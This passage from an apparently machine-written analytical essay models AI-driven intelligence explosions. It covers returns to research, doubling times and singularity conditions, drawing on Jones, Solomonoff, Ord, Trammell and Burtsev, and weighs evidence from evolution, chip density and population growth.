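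where φ corresponds to 1 − β. They prove that A becomes infinite in finite time whenever φ is above zero, meaning whenever β is below 1. The software loop has the same threshold when there is no duplication, although its feedback comes from better software on a fixed stock of chips and theirs comes from investment. They call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date.

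### When convex returns mean acceleration

We can now work out how the convexity of intelligence improvement in design effort relates to acceleration. Suppose first that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ = 1. Let E be all the research done so far, including the work it took to reach the starting level. Jones's equation then gives the improvement from one more unit of effort as

dA/dE = δA^(1−β)

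and the solution is that A is proportional to E^(1/β), which is E^r because λ = 1. If r is 2, doubling all the effort ever made quadruples A. If r is 0.5, it raises A by 41%. Without duplication, then, the curve is convex exactly when the loop accelerates.

With duplication, improvement can be convex in effort without the automated loop accelerating. Ten people working for a century and a thousand people working for a year both put in a thousand researcher-years, but the ten get further if λ is below 1, so improvement no longer depends on total effort alone. For a team of constant size, A is still proportional to E^(1/β), and the curve is convex whenever β is below 1. But the automated loop accelerates only if β is below λ, which is a stricter condition.

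For example, let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. With a human team of constant size, A rises as E^1.25, so each researcher-year adds more than the last. Once AI takes over the research, each doubling of A also doubles the workforce. The next doubling would take the same workforce 74% longer, but the doubled workforce works 52% faster, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Convexity for a team of constant size is therefore necessary for acceleration but not sufficient.

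The exponent that we would read off a graph of A against cumulative effort depends on how the workforce was changing at the time:

| Research workforce | Exponent on cumulative effort | Value if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 1/β | 1.25 (convex) |
| Growing by a fixed percentage a year | λ/β | 0.75 (concave) |
| Automated, in proportion to A | 1/(1 + β − λ) | 0.83 (concave) |

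The same technology can therefore produce a convex or a concave curve, depending on how the workforce changes over time. When the workforce grows by a steady percentage, the curve's exponent is r, which is above 1 exactly when the automated loop would accelerate. This result is useful because the number of AI researchers has grown roughly exponentially, and it justifies Eth and Davidson's definition of r in terms of cumulative research. Someone who measured the returns to a team of constant size and compared the exponent with 1 would be too optimistic about acceleration.

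### How long each doubling takes

The time that A takes to double is proportional to A^(1−p). Each doubling in the automated loop therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With no duplication, β = 1/r, and the ratio is

2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | p | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
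|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | 1.09 | 12, 11.3, 10.6, 9.9 | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 12, 13, 14, 15.1 | 14.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to about 41 months. When r is 1.1, the total is still finite, but it is more than 16 years. Although an r of 1.1 and an r of 0.9 lead to completely different outcomes in the long run, the times they take to reach a thousandfold improvement differ by less than a factor of two. Knowing only which side of the threshold r is on is therefore not very informative when r is close to it.

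The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but duplication, which λ represents, also affects how quickly. Davidson and Houlden give the general ratio between successive doubling times, which in our notation is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months, and the model reaches infinity after about 75 months instead of 41.

A loop that slows down can still be fast for a while if its first doubling is short. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software initially doubles in a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, and the modeled software level reaches infinity in under three months.

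### Solomonoff's model

The best-known precursor of these calculations, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), predates Jones's equation. Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there was as much artificial research capacity as human, the halving time would drop to two years.

He wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on AI researchers:

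dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = a · c

Cheaper computing lets the same budget buy more artificial researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper at a faster percentage rate. Solomonoff set a at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, c becomes infinite in finite time. If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community, c becomes infinite in between four and five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

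When c is large, the equation is close to dc/dt = kc², so p = 2. In the terms of Jones's equation, Solomonoff assumed that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0). Each doubling of the research workforce then takes half as long as the one before. The automated version of Jones's equation allows faster acceleration only if ideas get easier to find or researchers become more productive in larger groups.

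Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, since past declines in cost had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

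### What the equation assumes

The equation treats λ and β as constants. Eth and Davidson defend this partly by analogy with experience curves, in which the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as it has for decades with transistors and solar panels. They also argue that a power law follows naturally if ideas bring percentage gains but get harder to find. But experience curves mostly describe learning from production, and Eth and Davidson concede that a mistake about the form of the curve could overturn their analysis.

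The exponents can't stay constant forever, because the software for a fixed stock of chips can only get so good. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by subtracting a fixed amount from r at each doubling, so that r reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. In the table's case where r starts at 2, there is no singularity if r falls by 0.1 per doubling. Doublings never take less than about 1.2 months, and progress stops after 20 of them, at roughly a million times the starting level. But the thousandfold improvement still arrives after about 44 months, compared with 40 when r is constant. Proving that the singularity can't happen would therefore do little to rule out a very fast takeoff. A ceiling only a few doublings away would make a much larger difference.

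The equation L = C · A also assumes that research labour is a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Davidson and Houlden count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, and they admit that this conversion is speculative. Even equal amounts of labour can differ in value. They calculate that, if research also depends on computing for experiments, thirty times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.8-fold, while researchers who think thirty times as fast would speed it up 5.5-fold.

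Solomonoff raised the same issue in an afterthought to his paper. He wrote that it is better "to have two experts in the same head than two in the same ...", because people can exchange only a small part of what they know by talking. He expected that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive. If he was right, developers could gain more by building larger minds than by running more copies, and the equation may underestimate progress.

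Ord calls this a model of an "efficiency explosion" and something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. I think it is a lower bound only if the copies are good enough to begin with. If the next improvement depends on an insight that none of them can reach, doubling their number won't produce it, and the equation will overestimate progress. It will also overestimate progress if better software can't reduce the computing that experiments need, as Epoch AI warns, or if each new system takes months to train however many researchers there are.

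## Why convexity alone does not settle whether growth explodes

In the power-law model, any path whose percentage growth rate keeps rising also reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that this depends on the power law and isn't true of feedback in general. He lets the speed of improvement depend on the level of the technology in any way at all:

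dA/dt = f(A)

The function f gives the speed curve. If f can have any shape, we can't tell from its convexity whether growth reaches infinity, or even whether it is faster than exponential.

### Adding up the time

At level A the system improves at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the length of the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

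t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A singularity occurs exactly when f stays positive from A₀ upward and this integral is finite. The integral test is standard mathematics, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) had already applied it to AI.

The requirement that f stay positive is easy to overlook. Take f(A) = (A − 2)(A − 3), which is convex everywhere and behaves like A² when A is large. A system that starts at A = 4 reaches infinity after 0.69 units of time, but one that starts at A = 1 slows down as it approaches 2, where f is zero, and never gets past it.

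Convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a singularity, as a few examples show:

| Speed, f(A) | Is f convex? | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(1 + A²) | Yes | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | Yes | As a double exponential | No |
| A² | Yes | As a hyperbola | Yes |
| A² + 10 sin A, from A = 4 | Only in places | Roughly as a hyperbola | Yes |

With f(A) = √(1 + A²), A follows a hyperbolic sine, which soon becomes almost identical to an exponential. The speed curve bends upward everywhere, but the percentage growth rate falls from 141% per unit of time at A = 1 towards 100% as A increases.

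With f(A) = A log A (using natural logarithms), the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. Growth is therefore faster than any exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If A starts at 2.72 and we measure time in years, A is 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. By comparison, a system with f proportional to A² and the same initial speed reaches infinity after exactly one year.

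The last example, f(A) = A² + 10 sin A, bends downward over about 44% of each sine cycle, so it isn't convex. But the sine never falls below −1, so f is always at least A² − 10, which is 6 or more from A = 4 upwards. Replacing f with A² − 10 in the integral shows that the total is at most 0.34. Ord concludes more generally that faster growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others, as long as progress never stops.

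These results also apply to the effort curve. Suppose the automated workforce is proportional to A and researchers never duplicate each other's work. The improvement from one more unit of research is then f(A)/A, so the effort curve is convex exactly when this ratio rises with A. When f(A) = A log A, the ratio is log A, so the effort curve is convex, but there is still no singularity. When f(A) = √(1 + A²), the ratio falls as A rises, so the effort curve is concave even though the speed curve is convex.

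### How wide is the gap?

The functions that give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity occupy a narrow range. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple-exponential growth, and multiplying by further nested logarithms gives even faster growth, but none of these produces a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 does produce one, as in A(log A)^1.01.

Ord suggests that research might follow A log A, where A is the number of AI researchers, if each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, partly because it avoids an infinity he found hard to believe in. Ord concedes that a small amount of duplicated work, or a small rise in difficulty, would push research out of this range. If improvement were continuous, he would treat the possibility as little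 more than a footnote.

Singularities also differ greatly in how capable the system is shortly beforehand, so we couldn't work that out from the date alone. Suppose three systems all start at 2.72 and reach infinity after exactly one year. With a tenth of the year left, a system with f = A(log A)² is at about 22,000, one with f proportional to A² is at 27, and one with f proportional to e^A is at only 5.

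### Improvement in generations

AI systems improve in steps rather than continuously. Someone, or some system, has to design, train, test and deploy a better model before it can help with the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away also grows in steps, but each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation describes it well. In AI research, a step may last months.

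Ord therefore models improvement as a series of trips round the feedback loop. Let Aₙ be the level after n trips, and let ΔAₙ be the gain from the next one. Let Tₙ be the generation time, meaning how long the nth trip takes. A stays constant during a trip and jumps when the trip ends. If every trip brings some gain, his theorem is:

**A has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.**

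Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on every date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many trips take place.

The two conditions together are also sufficient. If the generation times add up to a finite total S, all of the infinitely many trips finish before time S. Since the gains add up to infinity, A passes any given level after a finite number of trips, and therefore before time S.

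A shortfall on one condition can't be made up by doing better on the other. The theorem also implies little about speed, as two of Ord's examples show when the first trip takes one year. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one trip, then 8, then 2,048, and then about 10^620 after four trips, which take 25 months. There is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, is infinite. In the second example, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This system does have a singularity, but it comes after about 100 years, and at 25 months A has risen by about 2.

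### A minimum generation time

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, infinitely many generations take infinite time, so there can be no singularity. Growth can still be extremely fast, as in the table, where every generation takes six months and adds A² to the level.

| Month | Level | Growth over the last generation | Average doubling time in that generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
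| 6 | 2 | 2-fold | 6 months |
| 12 | 6 | 3-fold | 3.8 months |
| 18 | 42 | 7-fold | 2.1 months |
| 24 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 1.1 months |
| 30 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 17 days |

With the same numbers, the continuous equation reaches infinity at month 6, when the stepwise system has only doubled. But by month 30, the stepwise system has grown to more than three million times its starting level.

The table also shows why a shrinking doubling time doesn't imply a singularity. The doubling time approaches zero here because each generation contains more doublings than the last, but every generation still takes six months. Ord therefore argues that generation time is the quantity to track, and suggests requiring AI companies to report it, especially for their main training runs.

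We don't need discrete steps for this result. Suppose that A rises continuously, but at a speed that depends on the level it had one generation earlier:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With a fixed delay T, how fast A grows during any period of length T depends only on its levels in the previous period. If those levels were finite, A stays finite throughout the new period. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential, but A can't reach infinity in finite time.

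Whether generation times have a minimum is an empirical question, and Ord's answer is a judgement, not a proof. Some loops are very slow. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while developing better training methods might take months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and instructions) in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so this loop would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model stayed the same.

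Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a further reason to expect a limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. In Jones's equation, however, a large enough workforce can produce any speed of progress. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and combining their work improve.

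If Trammell's ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. The ceiling can therefore rise fast enough to permit a singularity, but a minimum generation time rules one out.

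### How the choice of scale changes the curve

So far we have treated A as a number with a clear meaning. This is reasonable if A is the amount of research work a given amount of computing yields. It is much less clearly reasonable if A is intelligence, because people who agree on how to rank AI systems may still disagree about how far apart they are.

Chess is the simplest example. Playing strength can be defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly while its strength grows by 33% a year. Ed Felten used the linear rise in ratings to argue for logarithmic returns, but someone who measured strength instead could describe the same games as evidence of exponential progress.

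More generally, let B = log A. The speed on the new scale is f(A)/A, rewritten in terms of B:

| Speed of A | Speed of B = log A | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | On neither scale |
| A log A | B | On neither scale |
| A(log A)² | B² | On both, at the same date |
| A² | e^B | On both, at the same date |

The change of scale doesn't preserve convexity or faster-than-exponential growth. In the second row, A grows as a double exponential and B as an ordinary exponential. But it does preserve a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity exactly when the quantity does. Ord calls two measures "similar" for this purpose if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. When two measures are similar, we can look for a singularity in whichever is easier to use.

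Two measures of the same progress can grow very differently. Suppose that a system fails on 12% of tasks and that its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises steadily from 88% to 100% over a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 8 to 17 after six months and 100 after eleven, and becomes infinite after twelve. This average obeys dA/dt = kA² exactly, so a researcher who fitted the power law to it would find p = 2 and correctly predict a singularity, but on that date the system would only stop making mistakes on one set of tasks.

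The importance of a singularity depends on which quantity goes to infinity. Ord compares such an infinity to the one in the first mathematical description of a black hole's edge, which physicists later removed by changing coordinates. He warns that time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI system can complete, could go to infinity in a similar way. Even unlimited efficiency might not make a system generally capable, because today's training methods work best where a computer can check the answer.

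### What we can infer from measurements so far

Jafari and colleagues propose to detect runaway growth from data that companies already collect. They would plot the speed of improvement against capability on logarithmic axes and measure the slope, which is p in the power-law model. If the slope stays above 1, they infer that capability could run away, and they would tie safety controls to the result, including automatic shutdown.

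However, the slope depends on the scale. A quantity that grows as e^t has a slope of 1. If we add 10 to it, the slope starts at 11 and falls towards 1, although the underlying process is the same. Jafari and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the slope is the same on every scale that differs only by a positive multiple and an added constant.

Ord's objection applies even if everyone agrees on the scale. The integral that determines whether there is a singularity runs over every level from A₀ to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels that systems have already reached. Suppose that f is √A up to A = 100 and A²/1000 after that, with time in years. Starting from A = 1, the system takes 18 years to reach 100, with a log-log slope of 0.5 throughout. It then reaches infinity in another 10 years. Another system could just as easily have a slope of 2 at first and later settle into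 slow growth.

These examples contain an artificial break, but smooth curves can be just as hard to tell apart. The power law A^1.001 leads to a singularity and A log A doesn't. Yet A log A is larger from about A = 2.72 to about A = 10^3960, so over any range we could observe, the curve without the singularity would look more explosive.

Rising growth rates don't settle the matter either. Ord considers a measure of intelligence, A, that grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. If this pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and about three trillion times after two, but never becomes infinite. On a logarithmic scale, this path even has a concave speed curve.

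Ord still counts a slope above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at whether the slope is changing, and at how far and how quickly generation times can fall. Trammell's model predicts no explosion on a fixed stock of chips if the quality of AI algorithms has historically grown more slowly than the research effort behind it. If quality has grown faster than effort, an explosion is possible but not guaranteed, because the limit on parallel work may prevent it.

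Ord's objection matters more the further ahead we want to forecast. We need to know f at every level to predict whether A goes to infinity, but only over the next factor of ten to predict how long a tenfold improvement will take. A slope measured just below that range is a reasonable guide to f within it, unless something changes abruptly. Estimates of r are therefore more useful for forecasting the first few doublings than for deciding whether growth will ever stop accelerating.

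### Ceilings and the four phases

Something would stop a real system before its intelligence became infinite. Ord lists several possible limits at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. The lower limits are those of the available matter and energy, of silicon chips, of neural networks and of training data. A weakness in the AI system that began the process might also stall progress earlier. So we shouldn't assume that an intelligence explosion would end in a nearly perfect intelligence, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

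A ceiling may have almost no visible effect until the system is close to it. Ord suggests subtracting a term from the speed that starts out tiny and grows faster than the speed itself:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

If f(A) = A² and K is a trillion, A levels off at one million. When A is 100,000, the extra term slows growth by only 1%. Someone who had watched A grow 100,000-fold would have very little evidence that its ceiling was only ten times higher.

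Other limits restrict how fast A can rise, not how high. If there is a maximum absolute speed, A ends up rising in a straight line. If there is a maximum percentage growth rate, it ends up growing exponentially. A minimum generation time can have either effect, depending on whether each generation adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. Ord finds the second quite plausible, and it leads him to a path with four phases:

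- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at the human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI systems take over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Phase 3:** A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each generation raises A by 50%. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, A would become infinite at month 60. With it, generation time reaches one month around month 56, when A is about 130 times its starting level. A then grows by 50% a month, reaching about 660 times its starting level at month 60 and about 85,000 times at month 72. A hyperbola would fit most of the first 56 months well and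 later months badly, even though growth would remain extremely fast.

### Delay and hardness in one model

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines a delay and a ceiling in a single equation. It measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The feedback strength, g, measures how much a small gain in capability raises later research productivity. The "frontier hardness", h, measures how much the same gain reduces productivity by using up the easier improvements. Their ratio, g/h, is a reproduction number like the one for a chain reaction. A small extra gain in capability leads to larger gains later if the ratio is above 1, but its effect fades if the ratio is below 1.

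In Jones's equation with an automated workforce and no delay, g is λ and h is β, so the ratio is r. In Burtsev's version, both g and h can change as capability rises. The strength of the feedback also depends on how much of each potential gain survives testing, training and deployment. A system can produce excellent research ideas and still have weak feedback if its developers are slow to use them.

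Because of the delay, an extra gain can grow at most g/h-fold in each delay period, however many researchers there are. If g/h is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, the gain can at most double every six months. This agrees with Ord's result for a fixed delay. Because x is a logarithm, A can still grow much faster than exponentially.

Rising frontier hardness ends the fast phase. In Burtsev's main scenarios, capability x starts at 0, and the current approach to AI can't take it past 1. Hardness is 2/(1 − x), so it doubles by x = 0.5 and is five times its initial value at x = 0.8. Since feedback strength has an upper limit, its ratio to hardness must eventually fall below 1. A scientific breakthrough could raise the capability ceiling and start another fast phase.

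Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. The scenarios use a six-month delay and differ only in the maximum feedback strength:

| Maximum feedback strength | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
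| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

These figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to roughly match expert surveys and picked the feedback strengths, which nobody has measured, to illustrate different outcomes. The rows are still useful to compare. With a strength of 0.5, the ratio never exceeds 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a strength of 3, the ratio rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it before AGI, yet the interval between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12. The ratio determines whether gains amplify themselves, but feedback can save decades even when the ratio does not exceed 1.

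These five scenarios fix the delay, so they leave out the shortening of generation times that drives Ord's phase 1, although Burtsev's equation allows the delay to change. Burtsev also considers AI companies that accelerate each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published work and tools. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the reproduction number for the pair is 1.2. Measurements inside a single company could miss this completely.

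More computing power or more researchers can also speed up progress in Burtsev's model without changing the reproduction number. Ord ends his paper with a similar case, a constant tenfold speed-up. In the equation dA/dt = f(A), this replaces f with 10f, which doesn't change whether the curve is convex or concave and doesn't introduce a singularity. But a technology that used to double every year would now improve about a thousandfold each year, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

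## The record of evolution, science and computer chips

Several older processes of improvement have run long enough to show how the gains changed as effort accumulated, and the results differ widely. Calculated the same way for both, r, the returns to research, is about 5 for computer chips and less than 0.5 for the US economy. An automated research loop accelerates when r is above 1, so whether we forecast acceleration depends on which of these two records we use.

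### From ape brains to human brains

Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains for millions of years without any basic change in its method. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence about returns, because if each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. By his dates, the change from Australopithecus, an early relative that walked upright, to Homo erectus took about 3.2 million years, and the change from Homo erectus to modern humans took only 1.8 million.

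Fossil skulls show no overall slowdown either. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a brain volume of about 350 ml for the earliest members of the human line and an average of 1,499 ml for our species at its peak, some seven million years later. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that Australopithecus still had about 450 ml three million years ago. By these figures, brain volume grew by less than a third in the first four million years and more than tripled in the last three million.

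The brain's energy use, about a fifth of the body's total in humans, supports the same conclusion. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient neural design should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue was still worth the energy it used.

He also points out that selection can't use very small gains. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations, or about two million years. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen sharply, the evolution of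 intelligence would have nearly stopped.

Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence rose at least in proportion to cumulative selection, and that a mind improving itself along the same curve would undergo an intelligence explosion. I think the evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because an explosion requires more than proportional returns. Selection is like a research team of constant size, since the brains it produced didn't make it faster. In Jones's equation, proportional returns for such a team mean β = 1. Once the system does its own research, β = 1 gives exponential growth if no work is duplicated, and slower growth if some is.

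The fossils can't establish that, because they date the growth in brain size but don't measure the amount of selection behind it. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two long periods with little change, from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million. Nearly all the growth since 3.2 million years ago therefore happened in about 1.2 million years. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* reports faster growth within later species than within earlier ones, and interprets the differences between species as differences in how strongly selection favoured larger brains. If selection became stronger, brains could have grown faster even if each unit of selection had no more effect than before. Yudkowsky accepts this and argues only that returns didn't fall much.

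Brain volume is also a poor measure of intelligence. Homo floresiensis, a small human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml. Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how the brain works, which fossils hardly show.

Another objection is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture. There are far more of us, and we pass on what we learn. Going from passing on none of it to 1% might help more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, human evolution included a large one-time gain that further improvements to intelligence wouldn't repeat. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, and that AI systems could copy whole skills from one another. The objection weakens the main reason for thinking that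 a modest change in brain design produced an enormous gain in ability, though it doesn't affect the fossil dates.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about engineering from natural selection. Selection can't plan ahead, which is why it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should therefore find each stage easier than selection did. But even if they do, later stages could still be harder for them than earlier ones. He would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of Homo erectus and another ninety to reach human level, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure. However, AI developers haven't followed evolution's route. They built programs that beat the world chess champion long before they could build anything with a chimpanzee's general abilities.

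Survivorship bias is less of a problem than it might seem. Intelligence may be extremely unlikely to evolve, and observers exist only on planets where it did. But if it required a few very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of the planets where they all happened. The few million years between Australopithecus and us are too short to be a good candidate for one of them.

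### Chips and the whole economy

Human research gives us a better measure of effort, because companies and governments record what they spend on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. It defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by this number.

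For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort using the research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. By 2014, each doubling required 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad cites this eighteenfold fall in research productivity, which amounts to about 7% a year.

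For the US economy, the output was total factor productivity, how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

These declines don't tell us r, which compares doublings of the technology with doublings of research effort. (We can use annual effort in place of cumulative effort here, because the two grow at about the same rate when effort grows steadily.)

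| Technology | Fall in research productivity | Doublings of effort | Doublings of technology | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 4.2 | 21.5 | about 5 |
| US productivity since the 1930s | 41-fold | 4.5 | 1.7 | about 0.4 |

Effort doubled a little more than four times in both the chip industry and the wider economy. In return, chip density doubled more than 21 times, while the economy's productivity doubled less than twice. For chips, r was far above 1 even though each researcher achieved a much smaller percentage gain than before.

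The figure for the economy is slightly too high because growth slowed during the period. Bloom and colleagues allow for this and estimate β at 3.1, assuming no duplication, which makes r about 0.32. Their β for chips is 0.2, which again gives an r of 5.

Yudkowsky uses a deliberately naive calculation to show what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on improving chips. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers. If the researchers speed up along with the computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed reaches infinity after 36 months. This assumes that chips don't get harder to improve. With β at 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and speed reaches infinity after 42 months. The difficulty that caused research productivity to fall eighteenfold therefore adds only six months. Duplication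 would add more. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 5, speed reaches infinity after 74 months. Yudkowsky doesn't present his calculation as a forecast, and a real chip industry would have to spend years building factories.

The estimate for chips has several weaknesses. Intel accounts for so much of the spending that the decline may partly reflect one company becoming less effective. Chip designers also rely on ever faster computers, which a count of researchers leaves out. If we included them, our measure of effort would have grown more and r would be lower. Companies may also have adjusted their budgets to keep Moore's law on schedule, so the smooth trend could hide periods when progress became much harder or easier.

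The choice of output matters even more, because an r of 5 for transistor density does not imply an r of 5 for intelligence. If the useful research a chip can do rises only with the square root of its density, r falls to about 2.6. If it rises with the fifth root, r is about 1.

The economy-wide estimate has different problems. Total factor productivity also depends on management and regulation, and the US benefits from research done abroad. The estimate also averages over industries as different as chipmaking and hairdressing, so it could be low even if r is high in some of them.

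### Why population growth accelerated and then slowed

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size over most of the past million years. A larger population had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. Each doubling of the population therefore took about half as long as the one before. This corresponds to p = 2 in the feedback equation, as in Solomonoff's model.

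Growth could accelerate even if the economy's r is below 0.5, because the threshold of 1 applies only when a doubling of technology doubles the research workforce. In a farming society, the workforce could grow by much more. Suppose that the amount of land is fixed, that a third of output depends on it, and that the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. Each doubling of the population then reduces output per person by about a fifth, so it takes three doublings to cancel out a doubling of productivity. A doubling of technology therefore supports eight times as many people, and growth accelerates whenever r is above one third.

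This feedback weakened in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people had fewer children as they became richer. Better technology raised incomes but no longer increased the population as quickly. The acceleration could therefore have ended even if ideas had not become harder to find.

AI could restore the missing feedback, because a company can spend higher revenue on more chips and run more AI researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up. But if the stock of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency only doubles the AI workforce, and the threshold for r returns to 1.

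Kremer's evidence is also fairly rough. Population figures for most of the past million years are reconstructions, and he calculated growth rates from the same figures, so errors in one affect the other. The data are better evidence that growth sped up over the long run than that p was exactly 2.

### How the comparison determines the forecast

To compare these records directly, we can assume that AI does all the research, that its workforce grows in proportion to the technology, and that no work is duplicated. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the third takes very different amounts of time:

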